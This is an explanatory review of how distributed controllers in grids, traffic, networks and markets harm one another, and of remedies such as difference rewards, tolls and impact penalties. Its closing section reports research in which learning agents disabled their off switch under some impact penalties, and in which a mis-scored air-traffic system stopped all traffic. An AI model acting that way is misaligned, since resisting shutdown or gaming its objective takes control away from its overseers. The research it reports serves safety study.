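Suppose one controller uses pump 1 to control the level in tank 1, and another uses pump 2 to control the level in tank 2. The first adds a volt to pump 1 to raise tank 1 by 5 millimetres, but this also raises tank 2 by 29. To bring tank 2 back down, the second controller has to reduce pump 2 by 29 ÷ 8, or about 3.6 volts, which lowers tank 1 by 87 millimetres. Tank 1 ends up 82 millimetres lower than it started, instead of higher. The relative gain is 5 ÷ −82, or −0.06.

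If the controllers swap pumps, the relative gain is 1.06, which looks close to ideal. Shu and colleagues used this swapped arrangement with controllers that followed a fixed rule. But when they tuned each controller separately and asked for a higher level in one tank and a lower level in the other, the result was still worse than with no control. The score, which combines level errors with pump movement, was 28.6 with the controllers and 22.7 without them (lower is better). It improved to 11.1 when they fitted the controllers to recorded data and then refined the settings with an optimiser.

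Shu and colleagues present the −0.06 as the reason separate tuning fails, but that figure does not apply to the swapped pumps. The array describes only where the levels settle, so it cannot show how the controllers disturb each other before then. It still gave a rough warning across the study's four simulated systems. The further it was from the ideal value, the more often an optimiser starting from ordinary settings failed to find a good solution.

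### Deciding how to divide a system

Blizard and Stockar (2025), in *Optimality Loss Minimization in Distributed Control with Application to District Heating*, object that the array gives little insight when one action affects several outputs. They compare ways of dividing a system among optimising controllers by the loss each division causes. Their measure is a modified price of anarchy:

total cost at the equilibrium the controllers reach ÷ cost with one central controller

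The ordinary price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, which Blizard and Stockar consider too pessimistic because controllers easily leave it. They instead calculate the ratio from the point where the controllers settle after starting from a standard initial guess. The best division of the system has a low ratio, reaches agreement in few rounds of communication, and avoids large groups, whose decisions take longer to compute. A weighted sum combines these three criteria.

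They tested the method on a simulated four-user district heating network, in which pipes carry hot water from a central plant to buildings. Compared with a central controller, the chosen division increased heat losses by 1.9%, while a baseline method's division into groups of similar size increased them by 22%. Where the boundaries lie can therefore matter more than how many controllers there are.

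The calculation needs the central solution as a reference, which is hard to obtain for the large networks that most need dividing. The number of possible divisions also grows fast, from 15 for four components to 115,975 for ten. The result depends on the initial guess, since controllers that start from a different one may settle at a worse equilibrium.

### The cost of missing information

Controllers with compatible goals can also harm each other if they learn of a distant disturbance too late. *A graph-informed regret metric for optimal distributed control* (Martinelli, Martin and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss with spatial regret, which compares the real controllers with an "oracle", an imagined controller that receives data from additional sensors. Spatial regret is the largest performance gap between the two over all disturbances of a given size.

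Suppose a disturbance at one power station has a cost of 12 with the real controllers and 11 with the oracle, while a disturbance at another station has a cost of 9 with the real controllers and 4 with the oracle. An engineer who designs for the worst case works on the first disturbance because 12 is the higher cost. Spatial regret is 5, the gap between the two costs for the second disturbance, where better information would help most. The engineer can then adjust the existing controllers to respond more like the oracle, or decide that a new data link is worth the money.

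Spatial regret is never negative if the oracle has all the information the real controllers have and is optimal by one of three standard criteria. Otherwise the real controllers might outperform the oracle. In simulations of power grids with 5 and 16 nodes, controllers designed to reduce spatial regret handled disturbances at single nodes better than conventional controllers did. For the larger grid, the researchers minimised an upper limit on the regret because the exact calculation scales poorly. The method assumes a linear model of the grid, so it would not cover protection that suddenly disconnects a site.

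### Dividing the blame

Measuring the total harm does not show how much of it each controller caused. Suppose a transformer can carry another 100 kilowatts. One company's car chargers draw 90 kilowatts and another's draw 30, which overloads the transformer by 20, though neither company would overload it alone. The table shows four ways to divide the 20 kilowatts between them.

| Method | Company drawing 90 kW | Company drawing 30 kW | Sum |
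|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one company and measure the change | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Blame the one that arrived last (here the smaller) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Average over both orders of arrival | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Divide in proportion to demand | 15 | 5 | 20 |

All four use the same measurements. The first counts the overload twice, and the others reflect different ideas of fairness. The problem arises when effects combine, as at a capacity limit, but not in the two-controller example, where each controller does the same harm whatever the other does. A real case is the disconnection of two waves of data centres in Virginia in July 2026, where different settings in either group might have prevented the second loss.

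Sometimes no single controller could have improved the outcome by acting differently. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two learned controllers that share one reward. They get 2 if both choose action A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. When both choose B, they get one point less than they could, but either one would reduce the reward to 0 by switching alone. The shortfall is a joint failure, even though both controllers have the same goal and can see everything. Zhang and colleagues prove that separate learners can get stuck at B, because each learns to choose A only if the other already does so more than a third of the time. Rewards based on a controller's marginal contribution, which a later section covers, have the same problem.

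A simulation or digital twin can repeat the same day with any set of controllers changed, which no field trial can do. Dividing the blame by averaging over all orders of arrival, for example, requires the result for every combination of controllers. With 20 controllers that is 1,048,576 runs, although a random sample of orders gives a good estimate. The simulation cannot determine which method of dividing the blame is fair.

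A digital twin's results depend on what its model holds constant. In Hirth's simulation of car chargers, for example, the new peak almost disappeared once prices responded to demand. Spang and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their laboratory results for a similar reason, since a second connection on a real network might also use capacity that would otherwise stay idle. An operator can test a twin by using it to predict the spillover of a trial before the trial begins. If the measured spillover is much larger than predicted, the twin probably lacks some of the coupling, and its estimate of how much each source contributed to the harm will also be wrong.

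## How should a controller's objective count costs to others?

An operator that knows how much its controllers harm one another can include that harm in their objectives. Engineers have four main ways to do this, and the table applies each to the first controller in the two-controller example. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two controllers' payoffs, *G* is their sum, and *G*₀ is what *G* would be if the first controller made no effort.

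| Method | What the controller maximises | Part that depends on its effort *x* | Effort chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own metric only | *P*₁ | 10*x* − *x*² | 5 |
| Shared reward | *G* | 4*x* − *x*² | 2 |
| Neighbour-weighted reward | *P*₁ + *wP*₂ | (10 − 6*w*)*x* − *x*² | 5 − 3*w* |
| Difference reward | *G* − *G*₀ | 4*x* − *x*² | 2 |
| Price *p* per unit of effort | *P*₁ − *px* | (10 − *p*)*x* − *x*² | 5 − *p*/2 |

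With a weight of 1 or a price of 6, all four methods reach the joint optimum of 2. They differ in what someone has to know or simulate first, and in how they fail.

### A shared reward

If every controller's reward is the total for the whole system, none can gain by shifting harm to a neighbour. But such a reward is hard to learn from, because it also changes with what the other controllers do.

Suppose 100 controllers try efforts of 2 and 5 at random while they learn. An effort of 2 adds 4 to the total and an effort of 5 subtracts 5, so choosing 2 instead of 5 raises the total by 9. But the other 99 controllers' choices make the total vary between trials with a standard deviation of about 45. A controller would have to try each effort about 200 times to estimate that difference of 9 with a standard error of 4.5.

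Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, encountered this problem in a NASA simulator of US air traffic. They placed learned controllers at fixed points on the flight paths of 300 aircraft, and each controller set how far apart aircraft had to fly when passing its point. When 20 controllers shared one reward, a controller's reward could fall even after it made a good choice, because others had chosen badly at the same time.

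### Adding the neighbours' results

A narrower reward adds only the results of nearby controllers to the controller's own, each multiplied by a weight. Mendo and colleagues trained their antenna controllers with this kind of reward. The table shows how the weight affects the two-controller example and what price would have the same effect.

| Weight on the neighbour | Equivalent price | Effort chosen | Payoff to each, before any charge |
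|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of half the right size still achieves three quarters of the possible improvement, so a rough estimate is much better than none. Leaving out a neighbour has the same effect as setting the weight too low. If the harm of 6 falls equally on two neighbours and the engineer counts only one, the controller chooses 3.5. Counting too many neighbours brings back the noise of a shared reward, which may have happened with Koohy and colleagues' traffic signals.

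Nokhiz and colleagues write the objective as the controller's own cost, plus weighted harms to outsiders, minus weighted benefits to them. They would revise the weights as affected people report what happens. Their paper argues for this approach but does not test it on a real system.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that extra reward terms can change which behaviour is optimal, and that agents may collect a badly specified bonus in ways its designer did not intend. Ng and colleagues found that bonuses avoid this if they depend only on the change in some score of the system's state, so that an agent that moves to a better state and back gains nothing. Later work proved that such bonuses also leave the equilibria between several agents unchanged. They can speed up learning, but because they don't change the equilibria, they cannot remove an externality,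 and two controllers with such bonuses would still settle at 5.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares the actual total with the total if one controller had taken a default action instead:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all actions) − *G*(the same, with controller *i*'s action replaced by the default)

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the idea in 1999, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. The second term does not depend on what the controller does, so any change in its action changes *D*ᵢ and *G* by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other controllers cause. In the example with 100 controllers, it removes all of that variation, so a single trial of each effort is enough to show the difference of 9.

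In data routing, for example, a router might send a packet along link A, where it takes 5 milliseconds, or link B, which already carries another router's packet. One packet on B takes 2 milliseconds, but two take 4 each. A router that minimises its own delay picks B, which makes the total delay 8 milliseconds, compared with 7 if it picks A. With "send nothing" as the default, the total without its packet is 2, so the difference rewards are −6 for B and −5 for A, and a router that maximises its difference reward picks A.

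Wolpert and Tumer (2011) simulated networks of such routers in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. When each router sent its packets along their quickest path, costs per packet were up to 32% higher than with learned routers whose goals followed this approach. The learned routers also almost always avoided Braess's paradox, in which a new link makes everyone slower. In the paper's road example, a shortcut raises the cost for each of six travellers from 83 to 92.

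Calculating the second term requires simulating something that did not happen. Tumer and Agogino had to run their simulator once for the actual outcome and once for each controller, or 21 times per trial with 20 controllers. They also tried an estimate that required less computation. Each controller recorded the average number of aircraft that followed each of its settings, then applied the known penalty formula instead of running the simulator again. The table shows the results with two congested areas. The score combines delay and congestion, and closer to zero is better.

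| Method | Simulator runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of many random settings | 2,100 | −639 |
| Shared reward | 2,100 | −413 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | −277 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | −233 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | −220 |

For the same amount of computing, the estimate did better than the exact calculation because it allowed 21 times as many trials. This result depended on a known penalty formula and on only one controller usually influencing each aircraft.

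Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, used the same learning method with several rewards to train teams of eight simulated ground crews and aircraft to fight a fire. The average burn score, which measures how much burned and for how long, was 26.6% with a shared reward, 24.7% when each agent earned a local reward for treating ground at or near the fire, and 20.9% with difference rewards. Unlike the local reward, the difference reward gave no credit when two agents exactly duplicated each other's work.

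The simulator replayed each step with the same random events, such as where sparks landed. When the two runs used separate random events, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times higher. An operator would need an accurate digital twin to replay steps with the same random events.

Many recent systems replace the replay with a neural network that estimates the total for each possible action. In Moghaddasi's tests, this did no better than the shared reward. Four such networks predicted the team's total well but overstated the effect of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A network that forecasts total traffic delay accurately may therefore still misidentify which junction caused it.

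Engineers must also choose a default action. "Do nothing" has a clear meaning for a router but not for an antenna, which always has some tilt. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* uses the agent's average action, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) uses a randomly chosen past action of the agent. The default does not affect which action is best, but a poor one leaves more noise in the reward.

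The replay must also run long enough to include delayed effects. Moghaddasi's difference reward counted only the burning prevented in the same time step, so building a firebreak brought no reward for stopping the fire later. Difference rewards also do not help when two controllers are stuck on a poor option and would have to switch together to do better, like the pair in the previous section that both chose B.

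### Charging for the harm

An operator can charge a controller for the harm that one more unit of its effort does to others, instead of changing what the controller measures. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who wrote about such harms in 1920. In the two-controller example, the harm is 6 per unit, and a charge of 6 per unit moves each controller's choice from 5 to 2.

The version for roads is the marginal-cost toll. If *u* drivers use a road and each takes a time *c*(*u*), one more driver delays each of the others by about *c*′(*u*), the slope of the travel time. The toll is therefore

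*u* × *c*′(*u*)

A driver's time plus toll is *c*(*u*) + *u* × *c*′(*u*), which is also the slope of total travel time, *u* × *c*(*u*). *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) explains that this is why the equilibrium under this toll minimises total travel time.

On the two roads from the first section, where one always takes time 1 and the other takes time *x*, the toll on the second road is *x*. Drivers switch until 2*x* = 1, which gives the even split a planner would choose. However, time plus toll is still 1 on both roads, so no driver is better off than without the toll. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) reports that marginal-cost tolls never reduce the drivers' own costs, tolls included, in networks where travel times rise linearly with traffic.

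The charge leaves both controllers worse off. Each has a payoff of 4 before the charge is deducted and −8 after paying 12, compared with −5 when there was no charge. Together they pay 24, which is more than the 18 by which the total improves. They benefit only if they get the money back, and the refund must not depend on their own effort, or it would cancel the charge.

These tolls are attractive because the operator can calculate each one from the traffic on that road alone. But *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) points out that this works only if all users place the same monetary value on time. If they don't, the tolls make congestion worse on some networks than having no tolls. The theory also treats traffic as a continuous flow. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that with a limited number of separate users, the best equilibrium under the tolls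 is still optimal, but the worst case is worse than without tolls. The model with a limited number of users may fit a few large data centres better than it fits thousands of drivers.

An operator can also fix the total quantity and let the market set the price, as in emissions trading. If the two controllers may use 4 units of effort in total and can trade permits, each ends up using 2 units and the permits cost 6. This works well when harm rises sharply at a limit, such as a transformer's capacity, because the operator knows the limit better than the right price. The capacity-band payment for car chargers similarly starts from an allocated capacity.

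### When the price is wrong, late or the same for everyone

In the two-controller example, a price of 3 or 9 instead of 6 still helps. Electricity prices are harder to get right because the best price changes with the weather. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) finds that prices designed for a cloudy day perform poorly on a sunny one. It is also hard to predict how strongly households will react. According to *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior* (2026), their responses are small, many other factors obscure them, and data are scarce.

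A late price can create swings of its own. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, model a market in which the operator sets each price from demand in the previous period. If demand was high, the price rises and consumers cut back. The operator then sees low demand and lowers the price, so consumers use more again. For small deviations, each one is −θ times the one before, where

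θ = percentage change in demand per 1% change in price ÷ percentage change in supply per 1% change in price

If θ is 0.5, a price that starts 10% too high becomes 5% too low, then 2.5% too high, and the market settles. If θ is 1.5, the same price becomes 15% too low, then about 22% too high. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if θ stays below 1 at every price, and that the upper limit on volatility grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − θ). Batteries and smart chargers raise θ by making demand more responsive.

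They also simulated a day in which prices changed every five minutes. In one market, real-time prices made demand 2.33 times as volatile as without them. In another, where much less demand was fixed and costs rose more steeply, prices were 51 times as volatile. Further simulations confirmed that volatility rises with the share of demand that responds to price. Forecasting demand from several past periods instead of one did not reliably stabilise the market once θ exceeded about 1.05.

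*Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) found a similar problem in a simulation of many separate consumers. Prices that followed wind or solar output sometimes synchronised the consumers, so that a small price change caused a large change in demand.

These results seem to contradict Hirth's simulations, in which responsive prices almost eliminated the new peak from car charging. The results differ because Hirth's suppliers anticipate how cars will respond, while the operator in the 2011 model reacts afterwards. Real markets are probably somewhere in between, so better predictions may matter as much as faster price updates.

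Even prices set every 5 to 15 minutes don't reflect changes in wind, sun and demand that happen in less than a minute. *Online Electricity Pricing from Frequency Measurements* (2026) proposes a price that generators calculate continuously from the grid's frequency, which shows whether supply matches demand at that moment. Since the frequency is nearly the same everywhere, this price would not reveal an overloaded local transformer.

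Prices that are the same for everyone generally have this weakness. Hirth's review includes a simulation by Flath and Gottwalt of a small grid with 900 households, electric cars and wind power. When the price followed local wind but did not respond to the charging it caused, the peak need for reserve power was more than ten times as high as under a flat tariff. When the price also responded to local charging, the peak was well below the flat-tariff level.

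### Learned incentives and negotiation

An operator can try to learn the right charge instead of calculating it. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models one leader and several independent agents, with electricity tariffs among its examples. The leader offers incentives, each agent finds its best response, and the leader then adjusts the incentives to bring the result closer to its own objective at a reasonable cost. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the leader and the agent both learn over time. The paper proves that payments can achieve the best total result even though the leader doesn't control the agent and has to infer the agent's preferences.

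These methods optimise whatever objective the leader has. If the leader is an electricity supplier that maximises profit, the incentives it learns may still overload a local network.

Controllers can also negotiate directly. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two language-model agents divide bandwidth and computing power between two services on a simulated mobile network. The researchers chose several rounds of offers because a single round would favour whichever agent moves first. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (2026) uses negotiations of up to five rounds and addresses another weakness, which is that an initial proposal influences later ones.

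Each controller's final payoff depends heavily on what happens if they do not agree. Suppose the two can pay each other and share equally whatever they gain by agreeing. If both would choose 5 without a deal, they agree on 2 and each gets 4. Suppose instead that the first controller has the right to run at 5 while its neighbour stays off, so that without a deal the first gets 25 and the neighbour gets −30. They still agree on 2, and the total is still 8, but the neighbour has to pay the first controller 27.5, which leaves the first with 31.5 and the neighbour with −23.5.

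*Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025) runs into this problem when it measures how far its agents' agreement is from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair deal based on what each side gains over its fallback. If the fallback already gives one agent everything it wants, that agent has nothing to gain, and the supposedly fair deal is its preferred outcome.

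Incentives seem better suited to thousands of households, and negotiation to a few large companies, because even 20 parties form 190 pairs that might need an agreement. Negotiation is also slow. The simulated agents in *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (2026) divide capacity at intervals of more than a second, which is too long to respond to a voltage dip that lasts 50 milliseconds. Agreements can also harm outsiders, such as when an agreement between two cells increases interference for users of a third. So far, the evidence for both approaches comes from theory and simulations.

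### Owners who keep or distort information

Shared and difference rewards need results from every part of the system, which competing companies may refuse to provide. Marginal-cost tolls need less data, but someone still has to know how much the harm costs its victims.

If the charge on the first controller depends on the harm its neighbour reports, the neighbour may have reason to exaggerate. Suppose the neighbour reports 10 per unit instead of the true 6, and the first controller stops completely. The neighbour is then 12 better off, but the total falls by 4.

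The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from economics resembles the difference reward. Each owner pays for the loss that its participation causes the others, calculated from everyone's reports. Reporting honestly is then always an owner's best choice. However, owners can still collude, the payments may not cover any compensation, and the operator needs detailed reports from everyone.

### Who loses, and who decides

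Counting all the harm does not ensure that everyone benefits. Suppose one signal plan gives three districts average delays of 10, 10 and 40 seconds, and another gives each district 22. The first has the lower total, 60 against 66, so all four methods would favour it if they worked perfectly. Averaging over many days does not help the third district if its delay is always 40 seconds. Tumer and Agogino acknowledge that minimising total delay can be unfair to particular regions or airlines, and their score does not account for fairness.

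An operator can change how the total is calculated to reflect this. Adding the squares of the delays gives 1,800 for the first plan and 1,452 for the second, so the operator would choose the second. Max-pressure control has a similar tendency, because it reduces the sum of squared queue lengths. The operator could also set a maximum delay for any district, or compensate the third district. Money is a poor substitute in some cases, such as when an ambulance is delayed, and charges are a heavier burden on poorer people. Someone has to decide how much extra total delay is acceptable for a fairer result.

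Within one company, managers can choose the weights. A cloud provider can write limits and charges into its contracts. Between separate owners, only a regulator or an agreement can impose such terms, and the body dealing with the problem may not control the main incentives. In the British charging trials, for example, the local network operator could offer payments, but national tariffs, which it did not set, provided a much larger incentive. Nokhiz and colleagues propose a separate regulatory layer that sets taxes, subsidies and limits, above the controllers that make everyday decisions.

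Whoever collects the charges also needs oversight. An operator that keeps the money from congestion has less reason to build more capacity.

### Central control

A single controller for the whole system could avoid many of these problems. It can optimise the total directly, without prices or difference rewards, and it can change two parts at once when changing either alone would not help. A grid operator that controls car chargers directly also doesn't have to guess how drivers will respond to a price. In the Canadian experiment, managed charging lowered maximum demand, while making electricity cheaper at certain hours raised it.

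The main argument against a central controller is scale. Eight agents with 20 actions each, as in the wildfire simulation, have about 26 billion joint actions at every step. Wolpert and Tumer warn that central managers scale badly and can be brittle. Tumer and Agogino say that centralised planning of US air traffic, which looked one to six hours ahead, reacted too slowly to weather, so small local delays grew into regional ones. A central controller is also a single point of failure, and competing owners may not accept one.

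The benefit may be small where local controllers already coordinate well, as on the simulated three-junction road. A compromise is to set prices, weights and limits centrally and leave fast decisions to local controllers.

Designers of a central controller still have to choose the right total for it to optimise. When Tumer and Agogino's score counted only congestion and not delay, every method they tested solved the problem by stopping all air traffic.

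## Can a penalty on impact prevent harm to neighbours?

Charges and neighbour-weighted rewards cover only the harms an engineer has thought of. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that some gaps are inevitable, because any model of a complex setting leaves things out. AI-safety researchers have therefore tried a more general method, an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or the prospects of others.

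*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward covers only the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. An engineer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but could not list everything else the robot might damage. A general penalty on change would cover all such damage. Since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, an accidental change is more likely to do harm than good.

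Amodei and colleagues also say that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for the real aim of avoiding negative externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid ..." This proxy may work well for vases but badly for a neighbouring cell or street.

Most proposals have the same form:

reward = task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is an imagined course of events, such as one where the agent does nothing, and the deviation is how far the real course departs from it.

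### Penalties that protect the agent's own options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by what the agent can no longer bring about. For every possible state *s* of the world, they compare how easily the agent can reach *s* from the baseline and from the current state:

deviation = average over all *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

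In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can reach *s* at all and 0 if it cannot. Suppose there are ten states, and an agent that does nothing can reach all of them. Pushing a box aside puts one state out of reach, so the deviation is 0.1. Pushing it into a corner, where nobody can get it out, puts six out of reach, so the deviation is 0.6. With a weight of 10, the penalty for the corner is 5 points larger, so the agent avoids it unless the shortcut adds more than 5 points of reward. A cruder measure that checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline would penalise both pushes equally if neither can be fully undone.

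Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a*. The deviation is

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

Suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent would still be able to collect 10 for each after doing nothing. An action that changes these amounts to 6 and 12 has a deviation of (4 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.3. With the researchers' usual weight of 0.67, this reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2.

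The formula counts gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that does so can achieve more of every goal than one that people switch off.

Both groups tested their methods in grid worlds, simple simulations with a few dozen squares at most. Krakovna and colleagues found that the choice of baseline mattered as much as the measure. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off.

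| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody eats it |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It saves the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | Neither problem occurs |

Relative reachability and attainable utility both worked in all the main tests with the stepwise baseline. But the researchers tuned the penalty's weight separately for each world, using a score of the designer's true preferences that the agent could not see. An engineer who had such a score would have little need for an impact penalty.

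Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds. An ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in three of them. Their full method, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, avoided it in all five. A version without such a model still disabled its off switch. Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the box world, which suggests that many goals depend on the same conditions.

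*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied the method to larger and more complex worlds, though these were still games. They were based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die. A single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in these worlds.

### Why these penalties miss harm to a neighbour

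Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about attainable utility and a related method based on future tasks. A broken vase is lost to everyone, so the agent's own loss largely reflects the harm to others. In infrastructure, a controller can often reverse the setting that harms its neighbour, so the harm may barely affect what the controller can still do.

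Suppose a controller raises an antenna's tilt by one degree and causes interference in the next cell. The controller can lower the tilt again, so every state is still reachable, and the simple version of relative reachability would give a penalty of zero even if the next cell lost all service.

Using the neighbour's signal quality as an extra goal in attainable utility preservation does not help much. *Q*ᵢ is calculated as if the agent will pursue goal *i* from the next step onwards, so it would lower the tilt at once and the neighbour would lose only a step or two of service. With the researchers' usual discounting, *Q*ᵢ totals about 250 steps' worth of reward, so this loss changes it by less than 1%. If the controller then leaves the tilt where it is, its action is the same as the "doing nothing" it is compared with, so the penalty falls to zero while the interference continues.

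### Rewarding an agent for the prospects of others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, count what other agents can expect instead. Their agent finishes its task and others then use the same space. Leaving out discounting, its reward at the end is

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(final state)

*V* is one estimate of the total future reward that others can collect from that state, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that the estimate is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and the others' future reward, respectively.

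Suppose an agent in a shared kitchen needs six steps to make a salad and a seventh to close the fridge, and loses 1 point per step. The next cook loses 5 points if the fridge is closed and 20 if it was left open and the food has spoiled. With both coefficients at 1, leaving the fridge open scores −6 − 20 = −26 and closing it scores −7 − 5 = −12. Even if the chance of another cook coming is only one in ten, leaving it open scores −8 and closing it scores −7.5, so the agent closes it.

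The researchers compared this method with an ordinary agent and with one that considered only its own future tasks. The table shows the extra steps for the agent, then for the next cook.

| Kitchen task | Ordinary agent | Own future tasks | Others' future tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Clean up peanuts before an allergic cook arrives | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
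| Put back the salt for a shorter cook | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheat the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The two considerate agents behave differently only when the next cook differs from the agent. If an agent has no allergies and imagines itself as the next cook, it cleans the kitchen but does not disinfect it. Infrastructure has many such differences. For example, a factory and a hospital need different things from the same power line.

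For the two controllers from the first section, this is the same as a neighbour-weighted reward. So the method can account for harm to neighbours, but it no longer lets designers avoid specifying what those neighbours value.

Increasing the weight an agent puts on others does not always improve the outcome. In a simulated workshop, an agent with a small weight returned a shared key while losing almost nothing itself. With a larger weight, it also carried materials for the next agent, which lowered the average reward of the two. In another test, an agent that put a high weight on a neighbour's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer path.

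### What does "doing nothing" mean for a controller?

A cleaning robot can usually stop safely. Many infrastructure controllers can't, and for some it isn't clear what stopping would mean.

| Controller | Possible meaning of "doing nothing" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna | Keep the current tilt | Existing interference continues |
| Traffic signal | Keep the current green | The side street never gets a green |
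| Car charger | Stay off | The car is not ready in the morning |
| Grid battery | Supply no power after a plant fails | The frequency keeps falling |

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes this as an open problem that researchers must solve before anyone can use impact penalties for continuous control. A dangerous baseline also makes the penalty too lenient. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

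A penalty that measures impact against doing nothing could miss harm at a junction. Suppose that doing nothing means keeping the current green light on, which would add 30 cars to the side street's queue, and that a new plan would add 20. Compared with doing nothing, the plan helps the side street. But if the existing signal timings would have added only 5, the plan makes the queue 15 cars longer than those timings would have.

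Engineers can use the existing controller as the baseline instead. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting from a policy known to be safe, even if it performs poorly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly subtracts a harm rate measured against a chosen reference action or policy. This approach suits infrastructure because operators usually have an older rule and records of how it performs.

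However, a penalty that counts only new harm leaves existing harm in place. In the two-controller example, suppose each controller loses 6 for every unit of effort above its starting level, equal to the harm that unit does to its neighbour. If both start at 0, they raise their effort to 2, the joint optimum. If both start at 3.5, neither gains by changing its effort, and each stays at a payoff of 1.75 instead of 4. If both start at 5, the most harmful of the three starting levels, the penalty has no effect and each stays at a payoff of −5.

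One version of the method in *Be Considerate* penalises an agent for making others' prospects worse than they were at the start, but gives no credit for improving them. The paper's main version also rewards improvements, so it would reduce existing harm as well as discourage new harm.

### Blocked improvements and undone ones

A penalty on every change discourages good changes along with bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. If it found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, a penalty on every change would discourage it from doing so. A traffic signal controller could lose as much reward for shortening an ambulance's journey through the next district as for lengthening it.

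Penalising only losses avoids this. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines such a penalty with the stepwise baseline and a concern for others. But in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the inaction baseline disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only losses in reachability or attainable utility. Operators need to be able to switch a controller off, as Amazon's engineers did with the automatic failovers in 2025. A possible compromise would count only losses in the neighbours' prospects but both gains and losses in the controller's own.

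A penalty can also make a controller undo its own work, as when the agent puts the vase back on the belt. This seems less likely where the reward continues, because a traffic signal that earns reward for short queues at every step would lose reward by bringing a jam back. It could still undo improvements that its reward doesn't count, such as a shorter queue in the next district.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to make useful repairs. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind may then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise penalty is based on a prediction of what would happen if the agent took no further action, so it penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as the door opens. Closing the door does not cancel that penalty.

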